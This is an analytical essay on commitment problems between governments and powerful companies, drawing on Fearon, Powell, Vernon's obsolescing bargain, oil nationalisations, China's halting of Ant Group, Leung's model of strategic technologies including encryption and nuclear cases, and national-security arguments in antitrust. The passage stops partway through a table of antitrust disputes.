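A clash between a government and a powerful group usually destroys something valuable, such as investment or a working supply of fuel, so both sides should prefer a settlement. A rising group can offer to keep obeying the government after it has become strong if the government leaves it alone now. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, explained why such offers fail between states. Once the rising state is strong, it can get more than it promised to accept, and nobody can make it keep its word. Its rival foresees this and attacks first, although both could have done better by agreeing. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

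Fearon argued that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, he wrote, it would have had great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, though it would not have invaded. The argument applies well to private power, because very few companies want to overthrow their governments. They are more likely to want lower taxes or a veto over the next law.

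The argument can apply to companies as well as states. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a broader list of reasons why people cannot bind themselves, including the absence of the rule of law and "the inability of one Congress to bind another". A company's promise is worth something as long as courts will be able to enforce it, so the problem arises with a company that may grow strong enough to defeat the courts or rewrite the law.

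The following condition is a simplified illustration that combines Powell's assumption about the damage from a clash with Fearon's assumption about who makes the demands. A state and a group are dividing something worth 1 a year. The winner of a clash takes everything, but the clash permanently destroys a share *c* of the value. The group would win with probability *p* today and *q* from next year. Both sides weight each year's value at *d* times the previous year's, so at *d* = 0.9, receiving 1 every year from this year on is worth 10.

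If the state clashes now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)/(1 − *d*). If it waits, the most the group can do for it this year is to hand over the whole 1. From next year the stronger group takes as much as it can, and leaves the state only what the state could have won by fighting. The state therefore acts now if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *d*(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

Suppose that *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.9.

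| Share of value a clash destroys | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.04 | Act |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.26 | Wait |

The group's prospects are the same in both rows, and the state foresees them equally well. The state waits in the second row only because a clash would destroy most of the value at stake. Dependence can therefore protect a group even when everyone expects its rise. With these numbers, the state waits if a clash would destroy more than about 63 per cent of the value. In the second row, waiting leaves the state with only 14 per cent of each year's value once the group is strong.

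A group that expects trouble therefore has a reason to make itself hard to replace quickly, and a state has a reason to find other suppliers before it confronts the group. Growing dependence alone can justify an early strike. Suppose the group's chance of winning stays at 0.1, but a clash would destroy 0.2 of the value this year and 0.5 from next year. Waiting is then worth 5.05 to the state, while acting now is worth 7.2. The Crown could end the Virginia Company with little loss in 1624, but by 1773 Parliament needed the East India Company's revenue.

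The illustration is harsher than Powell's own condition, because it assumes that the strengthened group takes everything it can. Powell asks whether the group could make any offer that it would have reason to honour and that the state would accept. Let B be the value of the whole stream, M₁ and M₂ what the group and the state could each secure by clashing now, and M₁′ what the group could secure by clashing next year. Bargaining breaks down if

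*d*M₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side measures how much the group's position improves in a year, and the right side measures what the state and the group save by not clashing. At *c* = 0.2 the improvement is 1.36 and the saving is 2, so a settlement exists and the state can wait after all. Under Powell's condition, the two clash only if doing so would destroy less than about 15 per cent of the value. Between 15 and 63 per cent, the result depends on how much the group would demand once it is strong.

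Slow growth also protects a group. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's about bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as strategic land. If each concession makes the rising side only slightly stronger, the other side keeps conceding and never fights. In Powell's version, a single concession causes a war only if it raises the rising side's chance of winning by at least *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of the value that a clash would destroy. At *c* = 0.2 the threshold is 25 percentage points, and above *c* = 0.5 no increase is large enough. A company that expands through many minor permissions may therefore never reach a point at which the government would gain by striking.

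A rising group can sometimes escape the problem by limiting its own strength. Fearon points to an old European custom in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too, so that they had less reason to attack it. A company might similarly sell a division or let the state own part of the company. This works only if the company cannot easily reverse the concession.

Powell describes two further motives for striking. First, a government may find that guarding against a rival for ever costs more than trying to eliminate it once. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". A regulator faces a milder form of this choice when it decides whether to supervise a company permanently or break it up. Second, a ruling faction may start a fight that the country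 as a whole would do better to avoid, because winning would help the faction stay in office.

The historical evidence for the commitment problem is only suggestive. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans. But Fearon concedes that the German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he thinks the preventive motive made them more willing to risk war rather than causing it alone. The evidence for companies is weaker, since nobody has estimated *p*, *q* and *c* for a real dispute.

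### Stopping an industry before it has owners

A ruler who fears industrialists can act before any exist by keeping out the technology that would make them rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, try to explain why some rulers did this in the nineteenth century when growth would have given them more to tax. They argue that new technology upsets the arrangements that keep a ruler in power. It may enrich a rival class or gather discontented workers in cities. The country could in principle compensate a ruler for the risk, but nobody can credibly promise to keep paying a ruler who has lost power. Acemoglu and Robinson call the fear of losing power in this way the political replacement effect.

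In their model, innovation multiplies output by α. The ruler has an advantage μ over any challenger, and this advantage is γ times as large if nothing changes. Citizens compare the ruler with a challenger who would bring in the new technology. The ruler allows innovation if

α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

The bracketed expression on the left is the ruler's chance of surviving if he allows innovation, and the right side is his chance if he blocks it. Neither chance can go below 0 or above 1. As an invented example, suppose α = 1.1 and γ = 3.

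| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of surviving if he allows innovation | Chance if he blocks it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 55% | Allow |
| 0.20 | 70% | 100% | Block |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | Allow |

Rulers are therefore most likely to block innovation when political competition is moderate. A weak ruler allows it because citizens will replace one who keeps them poor. A secure ruler allows it because he will still be there to tax the proceeds. The ruler in the middle row is safe only while nothing changes, so he blocks innovation and gives up the extra output. Acemoglu and Robinson class the United States with the weak rulers, Russia and Austria-Hungary with the middle ones, and Britain and later Germany, where landed aristocrats had secure places in government, with the secure ones. They also find that blocking is more likely when office brings large incomes from land and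 workers have little education, and less likely when a more advanced foreign power threatens invasion.

Their best evidence is what rulers and officials said about railways. The Habsburg emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the first one had to wait until he died in 1835. Historians they cite report that the Russian state under Nicholas I (1825–55) feared that factories would concentrate rebellious workers and that railways would help them move about. After Russia lost the Crimean War, Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, built railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. The fear was reasonable, since industrialisation brought unrest in the cities and contributed to the revolution of 1905.

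Neither refusal was total. Francis had licensed a horse-drawn railway from Budweis to Linz in the 1820s. Russia built several lines under Nicholas, including a state railway of about 650 kilometres between St Petersburg and Moscow that opened in 1851, although Acemoglu and Robinson write that it built only one. Nicholas's finance minister opposed railways partly because of their cost. It is fairer to say that both governments restricted a technology they distrusted and preferred to control it themselves.

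The output figures also have other possible explanations. Industrial output per head in 1860, on an index where Britain in 1900 equals 100, was 64 in Britain, 15 in Germany, 11 in Austria-Hungary and 8 in Russia. But it was also 11 in Spain and 10 in Italy, where Acemoglu and Robinson do not show that rulers kept out railways. They call their historical interpretation "necessarily speculative" and have no independent measure of how secure a ruler was, so the theory is rather easy to fit to a case afterwards. For instance, they suggest that defeat in the Crimea both weakened the tsar's position and revealed a foreign threat, and either change could explain why he gave way. Arslanov (2016) accuses them of systematic bias in their use of history, although he is criticising their broader theory that inclusive institutions cause growth.

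Nicholas and Francis both acted early, which slowed economic growth for their subjects. Japan protected its rulers with less harm to growth. After American warships arrived in 1853, its government came to accept industry but left much of it to a few wealthy families who were in close contact with officials. This let the technology in while making the new owners less likely to challenge the state. It also produced the zaibatsu, family-owned business groups that became centres of private power themselves.

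### When time favours the state

The economist Raymond Vernon described the opposite situation in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). He noticed that when multinational companies invested in mines and oil fields, the terms they won at the start rarely lasted. His argument is known as the obsolescing bargain.

1. A government has oil or copper in the ground but lacks the money and skill to extract it.
2. A foreign company could invest elsewhere, and does not know how much it will find, so it demands generous terms.
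3. The company builds wells, pipelines and ports that it cannot take away.
4. The risk passes, and local officials and engineers learn how the business works.
5. The company's threat to leave loses its force, and the government raises taxes, demands a share or takes over.

In the earlier illustration, this means swapping *p* and *q*. If the company's chance of winning falls from 0.3 now to 0.1 next year, and a clash destroys 0.2 of the value, acting now is worth 5.6 and waiting is worth 7.48. A government that lets the company finish building also gets a working oil field instead of the undeveloped land it would get by seizing early.

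There is still a commitment problem, but now the government is the side that cannot bind itself. In *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin model a case in which the company cannot bind itself either. Because the government cannot commit to never expropriating and the company cannot commit to paying high taxes, an oil field can end up in state hands even when the company would have run it better.

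The oil takeovers of the 1970s seem to fit Vernon's argument very well. Before 1970 eight developing countries had nationalised their oil industries, but together they produced less than 5 per cent of the crude pumped outside the United States and the communist countries. *Nationalizing Oil in the 1970s* reports that by 1980 state companies produced and marketed well over half of the crude for sale on world markets. Governments' control of the reserves had mattered more than private companies' control of capital and expertise.

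The dates of individual takeovers fit less well.

| Country | First major concession | State takes majority control | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1925 | 1972 | 47 years |
| Saudi Arabia | 1933 | 1974 | 41 years |
| Kuwait | 1934 | 1974 | 40 years |
| Libya | 1955 | 1973 | 18 years |

Governments with investments of very different ages took control within two or three years of one another, so something outside the individual bargains must have changed. If each government had gained leverage as its own wells aged, the older concessions would have ended first, probably in the 1950s.

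One likely cause is that governments learned from one another. Stephen Kobrin argued in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization* (1985) that the takeovers in Mexico in 1938 and Iran in 1951 discouraged others. After Iran acted, the large companies refused to handle its oil and pumped more elsewhere. Its exports almost stopped, and a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed its prime minister in 1953. Although companies could not move their wells, a government gained little by seizing them if it could not sell the oil. Mahdavi (2014) adds that a country loses much less by nationalising as more countries do so. Companies can boycott one producer, but they would have no oil to sell if they boycotted them all.

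The companies also had less spare oil by 1970. That year Libya's new military government cut the amount that Occidental Petroleum was allowed to produce. Occidental, an American firm, had almost no other crude for its European customers. It agreed to pay more, and the larger companies soon did too. Guriev and his co-authors find that between 1960 and 2002 governments nationalised oil more often when prices were high and political institutions were weak. High prices cannot explain the start of the wave, since Algeria, Libya and Iraq took over large holdings before the price quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. But they may explain a smaller series of expropriations in 2006 and 2007, when countries including Bolivia, Ecuador, Russia and Venezuela seized assets.

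### Bargaining or revolution?

Records of expropriation across all industries raise a bigger problem for Vernon's argument. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, counts 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. An act means the forced sale or seizure of any number of firms in one industry, country and year, so Sri Lanka's seizure of 233 tea estates counts the same as the seizure of a single copper mine. More than half of all recorded acts since 1900 took place between 1970 and 1976.

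Twenty-eight governments carried out 374 (63 per cent) of the 598 acts of expropriation that Kennedy recorded. More than 300 governments held office in these countries during the period, so the 28 averaged about thirteen acts each while the others averaged fewer than one. Foreign mines and factories were ageing almost everywhere. If ageing were enough to cause expropriation, the acts should have been spread much more evenly across governments.

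Kennedy attributes the pattern to political revolt against dependence on foreigners. Sixteen of the 28 governments came to power through a coup or revolution and three through an independence struggle. Another seven took office peacefully, by election or through a popular anti-colonial movement, and two fit neither path well. Most of the 28 had a committed nationalist leader, reliable support from the army, and an economy in which foreigners held the most sensitive industries. Kennedy's strongest case is Iran. It could regulate foreign companies as well as almost any developing country, but it still expropriated them on a large scale after the 1979 revolution. Its new leaders wanted to remove the Shah's allies, whatever the consequences.

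His method probably exaggerates the importance of ideology. He selected the 28 because they had seized foreign firms in every major sector, and a government that takes banks, mines, insurers and factories all at once is unlikely to be weighing each bargain separately. In the oil industry, by contrast, governments as ideologically different as Libya's and Saudi Arabia's reached much the same result. According to *The Role of Expropriation* (1981), the radical members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, seized fields outright, while the conservative ones threatened to do so and let the companies hand over control voluntarily. Ideology seems to explain the method each government chose, while bargaining power seems to explain why nearly all of them succeeded.

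Expropriations became rare after 1980, but not necessarily because companies had recovered their leverage. Kobrin noted that by 1976 governments had already taken almost all the mines and oil fields, so little was left to seize. He also thought that officials had become better at regulating companies they did not own, that memories of colonial rule were fading, and that indebted governments needed foreign capital. Kennedy doubted that debt would restrain them for long, since dependence on foreigners had caused the trouble in the first place. He warned that President Menem of Argentina was following "a very risky course" by selling the state oil company, YPF. The Spanish company Repsol gained control of YPF in 1999, and Argentina took back 51 per cent of it in 2012.

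### Companies that can leave

Vernon's third step fails when a company's main assets are mobile. A company can't move an oil well or a data centre, but it can move staff or withhold a design. In the 1970s, India required most foreign companies to reduce their ownership of their Indian businesses to 40 per cent. Many complied, but Coca-Cola left in 1977, taking its secret formula with it, and IBM left the following year. The government had the legal power to insist, but it could not make either company hand over what made the business valuable.

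In 1987 Kobrin tested whether the obsolescing bargain held for manufacturing in developing countries. He found that both sides had bargaining power, but it did not shift steadily towards the state as it had in mining. A factory that depends on its foreign owner for new designs, or on sales to the owner's other plants, is worth much less without that owner. The state's position improved mainly when the technology was mature and the plant did not depend heavily on the rest of the company.

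Waiting is therefore a good strategy for a government only if the company's knowledge spreads faster than the company creates more of it. In oil, engineers could learn most of what they needed by running existing fields. A company that replaces its technology every few years restarts the bargain each time, so the government never reaches the last step.

### Ant Group, 2020

China's treatment of Ant Group is hard to classify as early or late. Ant, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran the payment service Alipay, which had about a billion users. By June 2020 it had also helped provide about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer credit, but only about 2 per cent of this was on its own balance sheet. Banks and other investors supplied the rest and carried most of the risk.

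Ant planned to sell about $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest listing in history. China's securities regulator approved it on 21 October 2020. Three days later Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of stifling innovation. On 2 November officials summoned him and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 per cent of the loans they made jointly with banks. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, citing a change in the regulatory environment.

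The state was plainly late if we count from when Ant gained power over payments. Alipay began in 2004 and was a necessity for much of the population long before 2020. But officials had already noticed the danger. The central bank introduced licences for payment companies in 2010, and regulators restricted online cash loans in 2017. In September 2020 they published rules for companies that, like Ant, owned several kinds of financial business. Halting the listing was the most dramatic step in a process that had already lasted years.

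The halt itself looks more preventive. Individual investors in Shanghai had applied for more than 800 times the shares on offer to them. Once they owned the shares, any strict lending rule would have cost them money and made the government unpopular. If the 30 per cent rule had applied to all of Ant's consumer credit, the company would have had to fund about 510 billion yuan of it, compared with about 34 billion at the time. A clash after 5 November would have been much more destructive, even if Ant had gained no further influence over officials. In early November it did relatively little damage, because people could still pay with Alipay and WeChat Pay was an alternative.

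But a government that had thought this through would hardly have approved the listing two weeks earlier. The speech probably affected the timing, but officials had been preparing the rules before it. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported in February 2021 that some of Ant's hidden investors had ties to families that might challenge President Xi Jinping. If that influenced the decision, the case is closer to Powell's ruling faction than to a state defending itself. Most likely, officials were correcting lending risks late, and the halt became preventive because the listing set a deadline.

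A comparison with Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, makes the case for acting before shareholders have a stake look stronger. Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, and China's internet regulator announced an investigation two days later. The authorities then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and the company left the New York exchange the following year, after its shares had lost most of their value.

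By then the government had moved against much of the internet industry. In April 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its dominance in online retail, and in July it banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core subjects. Alibaba's shares fell by about four-fifths between October 2020 and October 2022, and the largest Chinese internet companies together lost more than $1 trillion in value. Regulation was only one cause, since the same period included pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and fears that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies.

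The leadership began to relent in April 2022, when the Communist Party's Politburo promised to support the "healthy development" of internet platforms. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. That July, regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan, just under $1 billion, and indicated that they had dealt with most of the problems. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a valuation of about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what had been expected in 2020. The state had clearly won, and in Ant's case the enforcement lag was less than three years.

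The government had shown how quickly it could act, and it then had to persuade investors that it would not do so again. Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, in February 2025, and a law promising private companies equal treatment took effect that May. But the Party controls both the legislature that passed the law and the courts that apply it, so entrepreneurs deciding whether to build a company like Ant have little to judge by except the government's recent conduct.

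## Strategic technologies: a model of the state, firms and researchers

Governments usually gain less by waiting when a company's main asset is a new technology than when it is a mine or an oil field. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) models how influence moves between a government, companies and researchers as such a technology matures. In outline, the government pays for the early research, falls behind companies in technical ability, and then tries to recover its influence through law and export controls.

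The model covers what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have uses in many industries, bring large profits to whoever develops them, and affect national security. The profits attract companies, and the security effects ensure that the state takes part, either because its armed forces want the technology or because accidents or hostile use could cause serious harm.

### What each side wants and what it has

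Leung gives the state three goals: economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit. Researchers, by which she means people at universities and non-profit institutions, want to do research, whether for reputation, money or knowledge. She assumes that these goals stay the same and only the means of pursuing them change. Four factors matter, and each can help one actor while limiting another.

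| | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Resource, shrinking | Resource, growing | Constraint, unchanged |
| Capacity to innovate | Resource, shrinking | Resource, growing | Resource, shrinking |
| Legislation | Resource, growing | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing |
| Public concern | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing | Resource, unchanged |

Governments fund the earliest work because they tolerate more risk than private investors do. Private money follows once the research looks likely to be profitable. Researchers who move to private funding no longer face the legal restrictions that come with state grants, but companies may discourage basic research or open publication. The capacity to innovate moves to firms because the work changes from making discoveries to designing products.

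Legislation becomes more useful over time because legislators eventually have particular products and companies to write rules for. This resembles the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, except that legislators at first lack anything specific to regulate, as well as a forecast of harm.

### Three phases

In the first phase, emergence and promise, several scientific breakthroughs open a field whose value nobody can yet estimate. Universities and government laboratories do most of the research. The second phase, commercialisation and proliferation, begins when researchers file more patents, investors put in money and the first companies appear. The technology spreads abroad, armed forces take an interest in the commercial versions, and people start to worry about misuse.

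In the third phase, consolidation and contestation, a few firms come to dominate the market through mergers and control of talent and infrastructure, and their disputes with the state become more serious. Leung expects this phase to typically begin with a sudden failure or misuse that frightens the public and makes new regulation possible.

She derives seven predictions about how the three sides will treat one another as the technology matures:

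- The state depends more on firms' technology.
- The state tries harder to stop firms from spreading the technology abroad.
- Firms face more public anger for selling to the state.
- State support matters less to researchers.
- The state tries harder to stop researchers from spreading what they know.
- Firms' support matters more to researchers.
- Researchers clash more with firms over ethics.

The first two create opposing pressures. A state that depends more on companies each year has more to lose by restraining them, yet the model predicts that it will restrain them more each year. The model gives no way to compare these pressures, so it can predict that the state will try to legislate but not whether the attempt will succeed.

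### Aerospace and biotechnology

Leung dates the first phase of American aerospace technology from 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to 1991. NASA, which Congress created in 1958, began with 8,000 employees and a $100 million budget. Private industry did much of the building from the start. Sixteen companies dominated missile production in 1959, and eight of them, including the six largest, were established aircraft makers. When the Cold War ended, state funding shrank and private investors paid for more civilian uses. The government began to lease capacity on commercial satellites and buy launches from private companies.

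It also tightened controls on satellite exports because it feared China. In 1999, two years before Leung's third phase begins, it put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons.

In biotechnology, the first phase runs from 1953, when scientists described the structure of DNA, to 1979. The second begins with *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), in which the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically modified bacterium. Companies rapidly increased their research spending, which soon far exceeded the state's. The third phase begins in 2001, when anthrax spores mailed to journalists and senators killed five people. Congress responded with new restrictions on foreign researchers and dangerous materials. Officials later set up an advisory board on biosecurity and limited funding for experiments that might make pathogens more dangerous.

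This sequence fits the model well, but the FBI concluded that the person who sent the anthrax worked at an army laboratory, so the attack was not a failure of the biotechnology industry. A shock can therefore bring private companies under tighter rules even if they had nothing to do with it, which makes the timing of the rules poor evidence of how powerful the companies had become.

### The encryption disputes, 1976 to 2016

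Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the American government employed nearly all the country's cryptographers, many of them at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon produced a practical version called RSA.

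The NSA reacted within a year. In 1977 it told an official at the National Science Foundation, which funded the public research, that federal law gave it exclusive control of the subject. When he challenged this, the agency backed down and offered to review grant proposals instead. That July one of its employees warned the organisers of an academic conference that their speakers might break export law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the agency tried to impose secrecy orders on two inventors' patents but withdrew both after a public outcry. It settled for a voluntary system in which researchers submitted papers for comment. According to Leung, it reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10 per cent of them.

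The state was early by most measures. Officials recognised the danger almost at once, and a 1976 export law already let them control encryption products, so they hardly needed a new rule. But they failed to enforce the law against a handful of academics, who had universities willing to defend them and a discovery that anyone could copy from a journal.

The NSA had more success with companies at first. In the mid-1970s IBM was one of the few firms able to design a serious cipher, and the government chose its design as the Data Encryption Standard. At the NSA's insistence, IBM cut the length of the key by more than half, which made it easier to find the right key by trying them all. IBM also changed some of the cipher's internal workings, which Leung counts as further weakening. But cryptographers later found that the finished design resisted a form of attack that almost nobody outside IBM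 and the NSA knew about in the 1970s. The short key was still a weakness, and in 1998 a civil liberties group broke the standard with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

By the 1990s many businesses wanted encryption, and the government looked for a way to permit it while keeping its own access to encrypted communications. In April 1993 President Clinton authorised the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. It offered stronger protection than the old standard, but officials could obtain a copy of each key under legal authority. The scheme was voluntary, and the administration promised to make exporting easier for companies that joined.

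The government received 320 public comments, of which 318 were negative. Manufacturers doubted that foreign customers would buy a product that Washington held a key to, and researchers at AT&T found a way around the mechanism that was supposed to give officials access. The Justice Department had agreed to buy about 9,000 devices to start the market, but everyone else bought fewer than 8,000. In 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced a second version in which private third parties would hold the keys, but it also failed.

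Export controls lasted longer. American firms could sell strong encryption at home but usually only weak encryption abroad. Many did not want to make two versions, so they sold the weak one to everyone. Foreign companies did not face these restrictions. An industry count in the 1990s found 210 foreign-made encryption products and 288 American-made ones.

Individuals also undermined the controls. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, free software for encrypting email, and it spread across the internet. Federal authorities investigated him from 1993 to 1996 and dropped the case. Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995, arguing that the export rules restricted free speech, and won in a district court and before an appeals panel. The administration relaxed the controls in 1998 and removed most of the remaining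 controls on ordinary retail products in January 2000.

The FBI thought the controls might have slowed the spread of encryption, and they gave a government that mainly wanted time to adapt more than twenty years to do so. But Americans were among those harmed, because they used weaker products than they needed to.

After 2000 the NSA bought more from companies and approved publicly known ciphers for classified material. It also looked for other ways to get what it had not obtained through legislation. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents that revealed a large secret programme to defeat commercial encryption. Reuters then reported that the agency had arranged to pay the company RSA $10 million to make a weak random number generator the default in its products. Such secret subversion does not fit easily under any of Leung's four headings, although it may have helped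 the state more than the Clipper chip did.

Technology companies responded to the leaks by encrypting more by default. The White House decided in October 2015 not to seek a law requiring access. The following February a court ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew its request in March after finding another way in. Apple had private power of a sort, since it could withhold something the state wanted and resist a court order for several weeks, but the state turned out not to need its help. The Justice Department's inspector general later criticised the FBI for not making full use of its own technical staff before going to court.

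### Where the cases depart from the model

Leung's sixth chapter compares the model with the three histories. She checks each of the 24 predictions in her summary tables against all three cases, and 53 of the 72 comparisons agree with the model. This is weaker support than it sounds, because some of the predictions are only that something will stay the same, for example that firms will continue to want profit. Of the 51 comparisons that test a predicted rise or fall, 37 agree.

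| Case | Predictions that agree, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Cryptography | 21 |
| Biotechnology | 18 |
| Aerospace | 14 |

She explains most of the failures with three factors. One is whether a technology began as a military or a civilian project, which affects the order in which the state pursues its goals. Aerospace and cryptography began as military projects, so the state put security first. In biotechnology, it mainly pursued growth until 2001.

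The state's influence also depends on how much the industry needs it as a customer. The state kept much of its influence over aerospace companies because they depended heavily on government contracts. In 2019 Leung could still apply this argument to SpaceX, which was competing for NASA contracts alongside Boeing. Since then SpaceX has built a satellite internet service with millions of paying customers, and Ukraine's army has come to rely on it, so SpaceX and governments now depend on each other.

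The remaining factor is how closely the public watches a company. Apple could not be seen helping the FBI, but less familiar network operators gave the NSA broad access to their cables. The model's predictions about public anger were therefore poor. Cryptography was the only field where firms faced a backlash for working with the state, and biotechnology was the only one where researchers clashed with firms over ethics, specifically over gene patents.

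These factors are plausible, but Leung arrived at them after seeing which predictions had failed. With three factors and three cases, she could probably have explained most patterns of failure. She acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test some of the further effects she suggests.

Some of the agreements are also doubtful. For cryptography, she records legislation as a growing resource for the state, although she concludes that firms won the disputes over export controls and compulsory access. The entry seems to measure how willing officials were to use the law, but a reader interested in private power wants to know whether it worked. For aerospace, her text describes increasingly restrictive legislation, but her table records no change.

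### How much three American cases can show

Leung built the model from earlier scholarship and "general intuition", and she says the case studies prompted some refinements. The cases are therefore not an independent test of the model. A fairer test would be to set out the model's predictions first and then check them against a technology she had not studied.

She considered seven technologies and chose the three that scored highest for economic value, security and range of uses. She also required each to have already passed from basic research through commercial growth to maturity. That rule excludes any technology that a government suppressed or kept for itself, because it would never have completed the sequence, so the selection favours the conclusion that capability always passes to firms. The same selection problem makes famous monopolies a misleading guide to how often governments act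 late.

All three cases also come from the United States in roughly the same half-century. Leung reports that American military research fell from a third of all research spending in the industrialised countries in 1960 to a seventh by 1990, and that private research spending in the United States had overtaken the government's by 1980. If private funding was growing faster across the economy, it would have overtaken state funding in aerospace and biotechnology whatever phase they were in. Separating the two explanations would require a technology that matured while public research budgets were growing.

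Johansen and Kruck (2025) offer a rival model in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*. They argue that officials want companies to be as capable as possible but also want to control them, and that more of one usually means less of the other. Officials are never satisfied for long, so they keep changing their approach instead of moving steadily in one direction. Their choice depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intense competition with other states is.

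| | Moderate competition with other states | Strong competition with other states |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate technological change | Build capacity jointly with companies | Build capacity inside the state |
| Strong technological change | Loose rules and self-regulation | Strict rules with enforcement |

According to Johansen and Kruck, American policy on autonomous weapons has gone through all four in recent decades, starting with joint capacity and ending with strict rules. Their model can explain a retreat such as the relaxation of encryption exports in 2000, when the Cold War was over and computing was changing quickly. It explains the Clipper chip less well. The government launched the chip in the same conditions, largely because the police wanted to keep listening to telephone calls. A theory about military innovation doesn't cover that motive, but it was a large part of what the state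 wanted from encryption companies.

Their evidence also comes only from the United States. Because the theory relies partly on how threatened officials feel, a researcher has to measure that feeling separately from the policies it is supposed to explain.

### Nuclear technology: a state that started with a monopoly

Leung left out nuclear technology because she judged its range of uses to be narrow, although she rated it highly on economic value and security. Nuclear technology is the clearest American example of the government leading. The government spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and it owned the plants that companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built or ran.

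Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and before any private nuclear industry existed. The Act gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material and almost all the facilities for producing it. It prohibited patents on atomic weapons and created a category called Restricted Data, which covered information about weapons and nuclear materials from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government.

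Several conditions made this possible. The state had paid for the technology and was its only customer, so it did not have to take anything from private owners. Enriched uranium and plutonium came from enormous plants that nobody could build unnoticed. Everyone had already seen what the bombs could do, so Congress did not have to rely on a forecast of the danger.

The US government had none of these advantages with cryptography by 1976. As NSA director, Bobby Ray Inman wanted encryption research to be "born classified", much as nuclear research was. Leung writes that the Restricted Data category came to cover cryptography, but the NSA repeatedly backed down in 1977 and 1978, which suggests that it had no comparable legal power. Even with such a power, it would have had to control an idea that required no factory.

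In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that allowed companies to own and operate nuclear reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. Supporters of the Act wanted cheap electricity and feared that other countries would develop civilian reactors first. Companies were less eager than these supporters had expected, partly because insurers would not cover a major accident. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money for the victims of each accident.

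The government had thus written the licensing rules before anyone was powerful enough to oppose them. This did not guarantee strict regulation afterwards. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and critics came to believe that promotion was compromising regulation. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and divided its work between two agencies. Control over American companies also did not keep the technology from other states, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

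### When national security protects a company

If a state depends on a firm for its defence, officials may ask colleagues elsewhere in government not to weaken the firm. Antitrust law is a good place to look for this, because a defence department and a justice department can want opposite things from the same company. *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (O'Keefe, 2020) examines seven well-known American disputes. They are not a representative sample, but they show that national security arguments can work for or against antitrust enforcement.

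| Dispute | Security argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont's explosives monopoly, 1912 | Officers wanted military powder production kept together | A court split the company but left it the military business |
| Standard Oil of New Jersey and the German firm IG Farben, 1942 | Their agreements had held back synthetic rubber | Standard Oil had to release its patents |
| Wartime antitrust suits, 1942 | Trials would distract firms from war production | President Roosevelt approved postponements |
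| International oil companies, 1953 | The government needed their help in the Middle East | President Truman ended a criminal inquiry, and a civil suit replaced it |
| AT&T, 1956 | Separating its manufacturing arm would disrupt defence work | AT&T kept the manufacturer but had to license its patents |
| AT&T, 1982 | One national network was safer than several | AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies |
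| Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, 1998 | The Pentagon would lose competition between suppliers | The government sued, and the firms abandoned their merger |

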